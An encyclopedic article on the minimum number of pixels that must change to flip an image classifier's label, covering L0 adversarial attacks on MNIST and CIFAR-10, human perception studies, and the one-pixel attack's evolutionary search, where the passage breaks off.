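# Minimum perturbation dimension: how many pixels must change before an image classifier's output flips

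## What the measure counts and how it is computed

The minimum perturbation dimension of an input is the smallest number of its dimensions that must change to alter a machine-learning model's output. For an image, the dimensions are usually pixels. If an image has a minimum perturbation dimension of 7, then changing some set of seven pixels to suitable values changes the output, but changing six or fewer never does. The measure is used in research on adversarial robustness, the study of how models behave when somebody tampers with their inputs. Papers in that field mostly call it the minimal L0 adversarial perturbation. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) covers the extreme case, in which changing one pixel is enough, and uses "dimensions of perturbation" to mean the number of altered pixels.

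### Images, scores and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives the picture as numbers. In a grey-scale image, each pixel is one number, its brightness, which researchers scale to run from 0 for black to 1 for white. In a colour image, each pixel is three numbers, one each for the red, green and blue channels. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels and 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, and classifiers usually receive its images at 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels and 150,528 numbers.

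The classifier computes a score for every class from an image's pixel values, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Robustness depends on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If a photograph of a cat scores 7.1 for "cat", 4.5 for "dog" and less for everything else, its margin is 2.6. A perturbation must push this margin below zero to make the classifier mislabel the photograph.

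Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with discovering that one can usually find an input very similar to the original that the network labels differently. Such an input is called an adversarial example, and sometimes the difference is too small to see. The minimum perturbation dimension measures similarity by the number of altered dimensions, so it is the smallest number that must change to flip the classifier's output.

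### The count for a classifier

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, which presents an attack of the same name, write the problem down formally. Take an image x with d dimensions and correct label y, and a classifier f. They look for the change δ that

minimises ‖δ‖₀, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

The symbol ‖δ‖₀ is the L0 norm, the number of entries of δ that differ from zero, and its value at the minimum is the count. The condition f(x + δ) ≠ y requires a wrong label. The other condition keeps the altered image a valid one, since no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white. Within that range nothing in the formula limits how far a value may move. (Strictly speaking the L0 norm is not a norm at all. Doubling every entry of δ would double a true norm, and it leaves the number of non-zero entries where it was.)

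Most work on adversarial examples limits the size of the changes. The L2, or Euclidean, distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel grey image by 0.01 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of 0.28, both tiny, but an L0 distance of 784, the largest possible. Turning one pixel from black to white gives an L0 distance of 1, the smallest possible, and an L-infinity distance of 1, the largest possible. According to *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026), L0 attacks minimise the number of altered features, not the magnitude of the changes.

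A model can therefore look robust under one measure and weak under another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a model robust to faint changes spread over the whole image might be substantially weaker against changes to a few pixels, and they note that the available benchmarks omit such sparse changes. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, compared L2 with L-infinity and concluded that the right choice depends strongly on the application. In their toy set of ball pictures, every pixel differs by less than 0.11 between a basketball and a football, so an L-infinity limit of 0.11 sounds strict but would let an attacker swap one ball for the other.

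The minimum perturbation dimension is different from the dimension of the subspace in which an attacker may perturb the input. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) studied the latter in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, for example by drawing a random subset of an image's values in advance and letting the attacker change all of them by limited amounts. The attacker does not choose the subset, and attack success dropped significantly only when it fell below about 10% of the total. This figure does not give the smallest number of values that must change to flip the output.

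### The count for a regression model

Some models output a number, such as a price, a temperature or a steering angle, instead of a label. Almost any change to the input moves that number a little, so "changes the output" needs a threshold. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defines a classifier as robust at an input if no permitted change alters the label, and a regressor as robust if no permitted change moves the prediction up or down by more than a chosen tolerance. The paper measures permitted changes by their L-infinity size. If we count altered dimensions instead, the measure for regression is the fewest dimensions whose alteration moves the prediction by more than the tolerance.

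In regression, the count depends on the chosen tolerance, which is how far the output may move before it counts as changed. A larger tolerance gives a higher count. A classifier needs no such choice because its output changes at the boundary between two labels, but Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, point out that regression has "no natural margin". Their attacks avoid the problem by altering only one pixel, limiting how much its value may change, and looking for the pixel that shifts the output most. For a grey image and small changes, this is the pixel to which the output is most sensitive, and it can be found by comparing sensitivities directly. They tested their methods on networks that colour grey photographs and on autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, and found both vulnerable.

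### Choices that change the number

Two papers can study the same classifier and the same photograph and report different counts without either being wrong.

Counts most often differ between papers because some are of pixels and others are of individual colour channel values. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a colour pixel once if any of its three channels has changed. Carlini and Wagner do the same, and add that they see no meaningful threat in an attacker who can change one colour plane of a pixel but not another. Balda and colleagues generalise this by dividing the input values into groups and counting the groups that contain a change. Cinà and colleagues let every attack in their comparison alter the channels separately, so they treat a CIFAR-10 image as having 3,072 dimensions instead of 1,024. Changing some number of channel values affects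 at most that many pixels, and changing some number of pixels affects at most three times as many channel values. The pixel count is therefore between one third of the channel count and the full channel count. If an image's channel count is 12, its pixel count can be anywhere from 4 to 12, a range wide enough to reverse a comparison between papers.

The count also depends on the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "ship". The untargeted count is the smallest of the targeted counts over all the wrong classes. Carlini and Wagner report targeted results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one drawn at random. In principle, the easiest-class figure equals the untargeted count. A target can also be used only to guide the search. Scionis and colleagues steer some runs towards a chosen class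 but accept any wrong label that comes up on the way.

Papers differ on how to count images that the classifier already gets wrong. Cinà and colleagues give them a count of 0, because the formula requires a label other than the correct one and the unmodified image already has such a label. Carlini and Wagner note that, in their easiest-class figures, a classifier that is right 80% of the time needs no change in 20% of cases. Croce and Hein, like Fawzi and colleagues, instead require a label that differs from the model's original prediction, right or wrong, so every image has a count of at least 1. The two conventions agree on images that the classifier gets right.

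A raw count also means different things for inputs of different sizes. Ten pixels are about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image and about 0.02% of an ImageNet one. As inputs grow, the count can rise while the share falls. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) gives a heuristic argument that, for networks with random, untrained weights and n-bit inputs, the smallest number of bit flips that changes the output is typically at least roughly √(n / (8 ln n)). This is about 4 flips for a thousand bits, or 0.4% of the input, and about 33 for a hundred thousand bits, or 0.03%. The larger input therefore looks nearly eight times as robust by count but only about one-thirteenth as robust by share. Trained classifiers may behave differently, but a comparison across image sizes still has to state whether it uses the count or the share.

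### From single images to a whole model

Each count describes one image and one model. To describe the model as a whole, researchers collect its counts for many test images and summarise them. The choice of summary can change which model looks more robust. For example, on five test images, model A might have counts of 0, 1, 2, 2 and 20, and model B counts of 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The mean is 5 for A and 2.4 for B, which makes A look about twice as robust, but A's mean is high because of the one image with a count of 20. B looks more robust by the median, which is 3 for B and 2 for A.

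Fawzi and colleagues define a classifier's robustness as the mean size of the smallest perturbations, which they measure in L2 distance. Cinà and colleagues report the median count. The median is more practical because they record the count as infinite when an attack fails on an image. A single failure makes the mean infinite, but the median stays finite until the attack fails on half the images. They also report the attack's success rate at a pixel budget k, the largest number of dimensions an attack may change (in their case channel values).

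Scionis and colleagues argue for reporting robustness at all budgets together, where the budget is the size of change that the attacker may make. Their robustness curve plots robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly both before and under attack, against the budget. When the budget is a number of pixels, the height of the curve at k is the share of images whose count is greater than k, and the area under the curve is the mean count. At k = 0 the height is ordinary accuracy, 80% for both models above. At k = 2 model A has fallen to 20% while model B is still at 80%. At k = 3 model A is still at 20% and model B is at zero. The curves cross, so the models' ranking depends on the budget chosen. Crossing is common in practice, at least for other distances. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget of a standard L2 benchmark on CIFAR-10, 17 defences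 moved by at least five places in the ranking.

### A linear example

For linear models, the count can be worked out exactly by hand. A linear model multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. Suppose a two-class classifier computes its margin this way from five grey pixels, with a constant of 2.1. The table gives each pixel's weight and current value, and the most that resetting the pixel to black or white can lower or raise the margin.

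| Pixel | Weight | Present value | Greatest fall | Greatest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.70 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −2.0 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

Pixel 1 has a positive weight, so setting it to 0 reduces the margin most, by 3.0 × 0.70 = 2.1. Pixel 2 has a negative weight, so setting it to 1 reduces the margin most, by 1.5 × 0.60 = 0.9. The margin is 2.6, and no single pixel can reduce it by more than 2.1. Changing both pixels reduces it by 3.0, to −0.4, which flips the label, so the count is 2.

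For a linear model, one sorts the pixels by the most each can reduce the margin between the predicted class and a rival, then adds these reductions from the largest down until the total exceeds the margin. The number of pixels added is the minimum, because each pixel's contribution is independent of the others, so no other set of the same size can reduce the margin more. With more than two classes, one repeats this for each rival class and keeps the smallest number.

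The same five pixels can also be inputs to a regression model with a tolerance of 3.5. The two pixels that lower the output most reduce it by 3.0 together, which is within the tolerance. Adding the third brings the reduction to 3.6, which exceeds it, so the downward count is 3. Different pixels matter for increases. Pixels 5 and 4, the least useful for lowering the output, raise it by 2.4 and 1.7, or 4.1 together, so the upward count is 2. The definition accepts a change in either direction, so the count for this input is the smaller of the two, 2, and checking only decreases would overstate it.

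### Why sorting fails for deep networks

A deep network passes its input through several layers and applies a non-linear step between them. The most common is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. This step makes one pixel's effect on the output depend on the values of other pixels.

Ranking pixels by their individual effects can give the wrong count. Suppose an image has four black pixels a, b, c and d, where black is 0 and white is 1. The network's margin is 1 − 2·relu(a + b − 1) − 0.4c − 0.3d, and the label flips when the margin falls below 0. Turning only a or only b white does nothing, because a + b − 1 is then 0. Turning c white lowers the margin by 0.4, and turning d white lowers it by 0.3. Ranking therefore puts c and d first, and turning pixels white in that order flips the label only after all four have changed. The true count is 2,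 because turning a and b white together takes the margin from 1 to −1. Summing individual effects can also make the count too low. If two pixels feed a unit that either one can saturate, each may lower the margin by 0.6 alone, while both together still lower it by only 0.6. With a starting margin of 1, the summed effect of 1.2 wrongly predicts that changing both pixels flips the label.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives reason to think that no fast method works for every kind of classifier. It studies models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, and the problem of deciding whether flipping at most k inputs can change the output, which it calls "minimum change required". The paper proves that sorting solves this problem quickly for linear models. Decision trees also allow a quick answer, by working up from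 the leaves and recording at each branching point the fewest flips that lead to the other output. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on every case as the problem grows, and that a fast method would also yield fast methods for all other NP-complete problems.

The proof shows that a network can encode a known hard puzzle, in which one must choose at most k points of a diagram so that every line touches a chosen point. Finding the smallest count for such a network would solve the puzzle. A network with only a few layers can encode it, although a finer analysis in the same paper indicates that finding the count gets harder with depth. These are worst-case results, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. They rule out a fast method that works for every network, provided that NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as nearly all computer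 scientists believe. They do not establish how hard it is to find the count for a particular trained classifier and photograph. Checking every set of pixels is possible in principle, but the number of sets soon becomes enormous.

Following the gradient, the usual way to train and attack networks, does not work directly either. A gradient gives the direction in which a small step helps most, but the number of altered pixels rises by one as soon as a pixel changes at all and then stays the same however much further that pixel changes. Cinà and colleagues therefore replace the L0 norm with a smooth approximation. One of Croce and Hein's two attacks uses gradients without such an approximation. It fixes the number of pixels that may change, follows the gradient of the classifier's error, and after each step undoes the changes to all but that number of pixels.

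### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the attacker's access

For a deep network, researchers can therefore usually obtain only a range. Carlini and Wagner distinguish between evaluating robustness by constructing attacks, which demonstrate an upper bound, and by proving a lower bound. Suppose a few-pixel attack, which searches for a small set of pixels and new values for them, flips a label by changing seven pixels. The minimum is then at most 7, and it may be lower because the search may have missed a smaller set. Suppose also that a proof, called a certificate, shows that no change of up to three pixels can alter the output on that image. The minimum is then between 4 and 7, and only a better attack or a stronger proof can narrow the range.

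Nearly all published counts for deep networks come from attacks, and each attack's count is at or above the true minimum. The plotted robustness curve therefore lies on or above the true curve, and the model looks at least as robust as it is. Scionis and colleagues stress that high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the usual evaluation does not show which. They recommend running many different attacks and keeping the smallest count for each image. This can only improve the estimate, but the result is still an upper bound. Carlini and Wagner add that proofs are sound but much harder to carry out in practice, and that every attempt up to 2016 had needed approximations.

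The minimum count depends only on the model and the image, but the tightness of the upper bound depends partly on what the attacker can see. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, such as its weights and gradients. A black-box attack uses only its outputs, which may be the scores for all classes or just the winning label. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists the two separately in its taxonomy of attacks. Cinà and colleagues choose the white-box setting for worst-case evaluation because it gives the search more information. White-box attacks do not always perform better, however, and the black-box method of Croce and Hein matched or beat the white-box few-pixel attacks of its day. Keeping a model's internals secret also gives limited protection. Carlini and Wagner point to earlier work in which attackers with black-box access trained a substitute model, attacked it with full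 knowledge of its internals, and used the resulting images against the original.

### The argument from spoofing

Some people treat the count as a measure of how well a model resists spoofing, in which an attacker doctors an input to obtain a false output. This assumes that each dimension the attacker changes takes about the same effort, and that a large change takes no more effort than a small one because the attacker can set the dimension to any valid value.

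An attacker might try to spoof the input to a model that reads fifty separate sensors in a factory. The attacker must break into a sensor to falsify its reading, but can then make it report anything. If each break-in takes the same effort, an input that needs at least twenty false readings to change the model's output takes ten times as much work to spoof as one that needs two. The least effort needed to spoof an input is then proportional to its minimum perturbation dimension, and a model with higher counts is harder to spoof. L2 and L-infinity distances would be the wrong measures here because they depend on the size of the changes, which doesn't affect the attacker's effort.

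Croce and Hein write that an L0 attack basically tests how vulnerable a model is to failing pixels or to large changes confined to one part of an object, such as a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windscreen.

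## Handwritten digits: the first counts and how they fell

Early pixel counts for neural networks came from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Its images are greyscale and measure 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 pixels, with light strokes on a black background. Between 2015 and 2019, three attacks reduced the number of pixels needed to change a digit's label from several dozen to about seven. When researchers ran the attacks on the same network, the later ones still found smaller sets of pixels, so better searching explains much of the fall.

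### Adding pixels two at a time

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) attacked a network based on LeNet, a well-studied design for reading digits. Their saliency map attack is white-box and targeted at a specific wrong digit, such as 3.

The attack begins with the Jacobian, a table with one entry for each pairing of a pixel with a class. Each entry is the rate at which the class's output rises as the pixel gets brighter. A useful pixel raises the output for 3 and lowers the combined output of the other nine digits. The attack rates each pixel by multiplying the sizes of these two effects, and gives a zero to any pixel that lacks either one. The ratings for the whole image form the saliency map.

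Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack rates pairs. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, brightening one pixel raises the target at a rate of 5 but also raises the other classes at 0.1. Brightening a second pixel lowers the other classes at 6 but also lowers the target at 0.5. Neither pixel qualifies alone, but together they raise the target at 4.5 and lower the others at 5.9, which gives the pair a rating of about 26.6.

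The attack turns both pixels of the best pair fully white and removes them from the search. It then recomputes the Jacobian for the altered image and picks the next pair. It stops when the network assigns the image to the target class, when no pixels remain, or when it reaches a cap on the number of altered pixels. Papernot and colleagues set the cap at 14.5% of the image, which allows 56 pairs, or 112 pixels.

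The attack was run on 30,000 digits with all nine wrong targets for each, 270,000 attempts in total. It succeeded in 97.10% of them, and the successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or 32 out of 784. In a smaller trial with one example of each digit, the share ranged from 0.26% to 13.78%, or from 2 pixels to 108. The hardest targets were 1 and 7, perhaps because brightening pixels cannot thin a digit down to a stroke or two. A version that darkened pixels instead succeeded only 64.7% of the time. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports a rerun that changed 34.8 pixels on average, close to the original figure.

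An average of 32 is still only an upper bound, and the method suggests it is a loose one. The attack never undoes a change, even if later changes make it unnecessary. It also chooses pixels using derivatives, which describe the effect of a tiny change, but then changes those pixels as much as possible.

### Removing pixels one at a time

Carlini and Wagner work in the opposite direction. Their L0 attack starts with permission to change every pixel and withdraws it from one pixel after another. In each round it solves an easier problem, in which the size of the change matters but the number of pixels does not. It looks for the change δ that minimises

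‖δ‖₂² + c · max(highest score of any other class − target's score, 0),

while every pixel stays between black and white. The first term keeps the change small in L2 distance. The second falls to zero once the target's score catches up with the highest of the others. The constant c sets the balance between them. The attack starts with c at 0.0001 and doubles it until the solution produces the target label. Gradient descent can handle this problem because, unlike a pixel count, the L2 term varies smoothly.

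The solution usually changes many pixels, and the attack next estimates which of them matters least. It multiplies each pixel's change by the rate at which the second term responds to that pixel. It then resets the pixel with the smallest product to its original value and keeps it there. The next round solves the same problem with the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution to save time. When a round fails, the count is the number of pixels changed in the last successful round. Carlini and Wagner also tried the simpler rule of freezing the pixel that had changed least, but this left about 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

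One advantage over the saliency map attack is that the remaining pixels can take any shade, and the attack readjusts all of them after each removal. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives an idea of how much the choice of shades can achieve. It fixes 11 pixels in advance, the ones that vary most across the training images, and changes only their values. On a small network with one hidden layer, different values for the same 11 pixels turned a 7 into any other digit. (That figure is comparable with the others here only if all the new values lie between black and white.)

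Carlini and Wagner ran both attacks on the same MNIST network and the first 1,000 test images. They tested two versions of the saliency map attack, one using derivatives of the class scores and the other using derivatives of the probabilities the network computes from those scores. The table gives the mean number of altered pixels.

| Attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
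| Saliency map, from scores | 20 | 56 | 180 |
| Saliency map, from probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 |
| Removal attack | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |

For a random target, the removal attack needs roughly a third as many pixels as the saliency map attack. The network is the same in every row, so the difference is entirely due to the search. The saliency map attack's 45 or 56 pixels are consistent with the 32 that Papernot and colleagues reported, because they used a different network and their average excludes digits that needed more than 112 pixels. Carlini and Wagner set no such limit.

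The removal attack can also stop too early. It never unfreezes a pixel, so it cannot undo a mistake made in an early round. Carlini and Wagner describe the final set as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)". The attack could not shrink that set further, but a different set may be smaller.

Their comparison mattered for a defence called defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network assigns to each class, instead of on plain labels. Its developers had reported that raising the method's main setting cut the success rate of attacks on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner traced the saliency map attack's failure partly to rounding. Distillation makes the network's scores about a hundred times larger, so the probabilities come out as almost exactly 0 or 1 and their derivatives vanish, which leaves the attack with nothing to rank pixels by.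 The removal attack works from the scores instead. It succeeded on every image, changing a mean of 19 pixels for a random target, slightly more than the 16 it needed on the undefended network.

### Sampling combinations

CornerSearch, the black-box attack of Croce and Hein, uses no derivatives. It first changes one pixel at a time to each of its extreme values. These are black and white in a grey image, so a digit yields 2 × 784 = 1,568 altered images. (For a colour pixel they are the eight corners of the cube of red, green and blue values, which give the attack its name.) If the classifier labels any of these images differently from the original, the count is 1 and the search ends.

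Otherwise, the attack ranks the one-pixel changes by how far each pushes a rival class's score towards the predicted class's score. It makes one list for each of the nine rivals and a tenth for whichever rival comes closest. It then draws two changes at random from the top 100 of a list, applies both and checks the label, repeating this 1,000 times for every list. If no pair changes the label, it tries three changes, then four, up to 50. The draw favours the top of the list. The i-th of N entries has probability (2N − 2i + 1)/N², so the first of 100 is 199 times as likely to be drawn as the last.

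Random combinations help in cases like the four-pixel network from the previous section, where whitening a and b together flips the label but whitening either alone does nothing. Suppose CornerSearch draws pairs from a list of the four whitenings, with a and b at the bottom. By the formula, it picks a and b together about 2% of the time, so a thousand draws are almost certain to include that pair. On a real digit, the method can miss such a pair, because a pixel that has no effect alone may not make the top 100.

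Croce and Hein compared CornerSearch with older attacks, including SparseFool and the pointwise attack, on a single MNIST network, using the first 1,000 test images. SparseFool minimises the sum of all changes, which tends to concentrate them on few pixels. The pointwise attack starts from an image that already fools the network and restores as many pixels as it can while still fooling it.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean pixels | Median pixels |
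|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 99.6% | 83.9 | 46 |
| Removal attack | 87.9% | 46.0 | 44 |
| SparseFool | 100% | 19.4 | 12 |
| Pointwise attack | 92.4% | 8.8 | 8 |
| CornerSearch | 97.4% | 9.2 | 7 |

The median for this one network falls from 46 pixels to 7, or 0.89% of the image. CornerSearch relies on chance, but each of ten repetitions gave a median of 7. CornerSearch took about 10 seconds per digit, compared with 300 seconds for the removal attack.

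The removal attack's row shows much worse results than Carlini and Wagner reported. Their attack never failed and needed a mean of 8.5 pixels for the easiest target. In this rerun, which used another network and code from a public library, it failed on 12% of the digits and needed a mean of 46. The gap between 44 and 7 may therefore be due as much to how well the older attack ran as to CornerSearch. CornerSearch's mean of 9.2 also does not show that it is worse than the removal attack, because the 8.5 was measured on a different network.

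Croce and Hein's second attack, PGD₀, is the gradient method from the previous section. It changes at most k pixels, with k fixed in advance, and does not search for the minimum. Each of its 20 steps proposes a new image. The attack clips every pixel to the range from black to white, then calculates how much worse the match to the proposed image would be if that pixel returned to its original value. It keeps the k pixels for which the match would worsen most and restores the rest. Ten random restarts reduce the risk of getting stuck. A run for one value of k takes 0.06 seconds per digit, but a full robustness curve needs a separate run for each k.

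PGD₀ flipped more digits than CornerSearch at every tested budget of four pixels or more, so CornerSearch's counts were still too high for some images. On a second MNIST network, with a budget of 15 pixels, robust accuracy was 41.2% under SparseFool, 25.6% under the pointwise attack, 9.2% under CornerSearch and 3.6% under PGD₀. Testing with SparseFool alone would have overstated the network's robust accuracy more than tenfold. Newer attacks such as σ-zero search for still smaller counts, which are upper bounds on the minimum, while certified counts on MNIST provide lower bounds.

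### What people notice

None of these counts says whether a person would still read the digit correctly, or would see that somebody had altered it. Papernot and colleagues tested the first with 349 people recruited online. They showed participants original or altered digits and asked whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. A group of 74 people saw unaltered images, called 97.4% of them digits and named 95.3% correctly. Another 184 people judged 1,707 images with varying numbers of whitened pixels. Up to a threshold of 14.29% of the image, or 112 pixels, they named about 90% correctly. Above it the figure fell to 71%. A third group of 203 judged images in which the size of each change varied, and read them as well as the originals when no pixel moved by more than 0.7 on the scale from 0 to 1. (The groups add up to more than 349, so some people presumably took part more than once.)

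Papernot and colleagues' questions do not support their conclusion that people cannot perceive the alterations, because a reader can recognise a 4 while also seeing white dots scattered over it. Carlini and Wagner call the results of their L0 attack visually noticeable, even though it changes fewer pixels.

The number of altered pixels also does not determine whether people can still read a digit. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) recruited 399 people for three studies, one of which used few-pixel changes to MNIST digits. Some participants saw untouched digits, others saw digits altered only to fool a network, and a third group saw digits altered to fool people as well. The third group's digits had about 4% of their pixels changed, much the same share as in the saliency map attack, and people named the original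 digit only 3% of the time. Conversely, Sharif and colleagues point to a slightly rotated or shifted CIFAR-10 photograph that looks much the same to a person but differs from the original in at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values.

When changing a few dozen pixels turns one digit into another, a classifier should change its answer. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pair of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s, and found a 3 and a 7 that differ in 63 pixels. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, needed fewer pixels by editing digits deliberately. They took a digit, found the training image of another digit that matched it best after a small rotation, shift or resizing, and copied across only the clusters of pixels that seemed to matter. This changed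 25.9 pixels on average. In a test with 40 people, 55% of the edits changed the digit that people saw.

A network that keeps its label through such an edit is wrong, even if its count makes it look robust. Jacobsen and colleagues tested several networks on the successful edits. An undefended network agreed with the human readers on 54% of them, and one with a defence designed against few-pixel attacks agreed on only 38%. Raising the count from 7 to 10 would probably be an improvement for most MNIST digits, but raising it to 40 would make the network ignore some changes that produce a different digit.

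*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested when people notice an alteration, using photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants strengthened an alteration step by step until they could just see a difference. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 people who passed all the attention checks. For a fixed number of altered values, both the size of the change and its position affected what people saw. In one comparison, the alteration always affected 288 red values of the cat picture. When those values were scattered at random, the median participant noticed at a change of 62 brightness levels out of 255. When they were around the cat's eyes, the median was 37 levels. Many participants never noticed a change to a single red value, even at 128 levels, the most the experiment allowed.

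### Limiting how far each pixel may move

These results support a common objection that the count treats a pixel that goes from black to white the same as one that brightens by a hundredth. The objection matters when a person may inspect the image, because a big change can reveal the attack, but it doesn't apply to the factory sensors in the previous section.

One answer is to count altered pixels while also capping how much each may change. The simplest cap is the same for every pixel, such as 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Croce and Hein object that a uniform cap ignores the picture. A faint grey dot is obvious on a plain background, but the same change disappears in a busy texture. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) had already proposed a measure of visibility that takes the surroundings into account. On that measure, the saliency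 map attack's changes to digits were the most visible of those compared, scoring 80.3 against 44.8 for the paper's own attack. The paper also notes that changes are easier to see in MNIST images than in photographs because of MNIST's large plain background.

Croce and Hein turn this idea into a separate limit for every pixel. They take a pixel and its left and right neighbours and compute the standard deviation of the three values, a measure of how much they differ. They do the same with the neighbours above and below. The square root of the smaller result is the pixel's local contrast, σ. In a grey image the pixel may then move up or down by at most κσ, where κ is a constant, set to 0.8 in their MNIST tests. (In a colour image the limit works on the pixel's intensity, so that its colour stays roughly the same.)

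A pixel with value 0.5 might have horizontal neighbours of 0.2 and 0.8 and vertical neighbours of 0.4 and 0.6. The standard deviations are about 0.24 horizontally and 0.08 vertically. The square root of the smaller is about 0.29, so the pixel may change by up to 0.23, to anything between 0.27 and 0.73. If both vertical neighbours were also 0.5, the smaller standard deviation would be zero and the pixel could not change. The rule therefore prevents changes to pixels in plain areas and along perfectly horizontal or vertical edges, where people easily spot a break. On a digit, this excludes most of the black background.

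The limits make the attacker's task much harder. On the second MNIST network mentioned above, PGD₀ needed no more than 15 unrestricted pixels for about 96% of the images (3.6% robust accuracy), but under the contrast limits, 50 pixels were enough for only about half (49.2% robust accuracy). CornerSearch was less successful, leaving a robust accuracy of 9.2% with 15 unrestricted pixels and 80.4% with 50 restricted ones. However, its restricted version usually changes fewer pixels than the budget allows, and the result is harder to see. Croce and Hein describe the changes as imperceivable, but they support this with example images rather than a test on viewers, so how well the contrast rule tracks what people notice remains open.

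A cap on the size of each change may not weaken an attack as much when the attack's other limit is not on the number of pixels. In *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied attacks on CIFAR and ImageNet classifiers with a budget for the sum of all changes. They added a cap on the change to each value and tightened it in stages. In all 18 combinations of attack and ordinarily trained model, a cap of 32 brightness levels out of 255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's success, and the median was 97%. The attacks made up for the cap by spreading the change over nearly three times as many values. This required applying the cap throughout the search, since trimming a finished perturbation lost up to 88 percentage points more. Spreading a change over more pixels need not increase its sum, but it does increase the number of pixels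 changed, which is why limiting the size of the changes pushes that count up so sharply.

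## One changed pixel: the 2017 attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers

In October 2017, Jiawei Su, Danilo Vasconcellos Vargas and Kouichi Sakurai of Kyushu University in Japan reported that changing one pixel, the minimum possible, was enough to make a classifier mislabel many small colour photographs it had classified correctly. The abstract of *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* gives the share as 68.36% of CIFAR-10 images, but that figure comes from an altered version of the test set. On the standard test set, the attack succeeded on 22.6 to 35.2% of images, depending on the network.

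### Critical pixels

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) had already flipped labels with one pixel in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*. They call a pixel critical if changing it alone makes the network misclassify the image. To find critical pixels, they drew 512 pixels at random from each CIFAR-10 image and checked the label after changing each one. They replaced each of the pixel's colour values with a fixed number p, keeping the original sign because their image scale included negative values. With p set to 1, a single pixel sometimes turned an automobile into a truck or a cat into a dog. With p set to 100, almost 80% of the randomly drawn pixels in CIFAR-10 images were critical.

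The 80% figure is weak evidence about the minimum perturbation dimension, because a p of 100 can produce colours that no real image contains and the definition allows only valid images. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan considered this a shortcoming and moved on to a search that keeps every colour valid but changes about 30 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. The Kyushu researchers instead kept the limit of one pixel and improved the search.

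### Evolving a position and a colour

A one-pixel change to a CIFAR-10 image can use any of 1,024 positions and about 16.8 million colours, which gives some 17 billion possible changes. The attack searches them using differential evolution, a general optimisation method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines them into new ones. Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values.

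The search begins with 400 random candidates. Their positions are spread evenly over the image, and their colour values scatter widely around 128, the middle of the range from 0 to 255. The attack applies each candidate to its own copy of the image, runs the classifier on every copy and records the class probabilities. If the image shows a cat and the target is "dog", a candidate's quality is the probability the classifier assigns to "dog".

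In each round, the attack compares every candidate with one challenger. To build a challenger, it picks three candidates at random, A, B and C, and computes A + 0.5 × (B − C) for each of the five numbers.

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| B | 18 | 9 | 210 | 100 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 15 | 130 | 160 | 50 |
| 0.5 × (B − C) | 4 | −3 | 40 | −30 | −10 |
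| Challenger | 16 | 17 | 240 | 10 | 80 |

This challenger puts a strong red pixel at column 16, row 17. The attack compares it only with the candidate it would replace, which need not be A, B or C. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.18 with that candidate's pixel and 0.31 with the challenger's, the challenger replaces the candidate. If the challenger doesn't raise the probability, the attack discards it.

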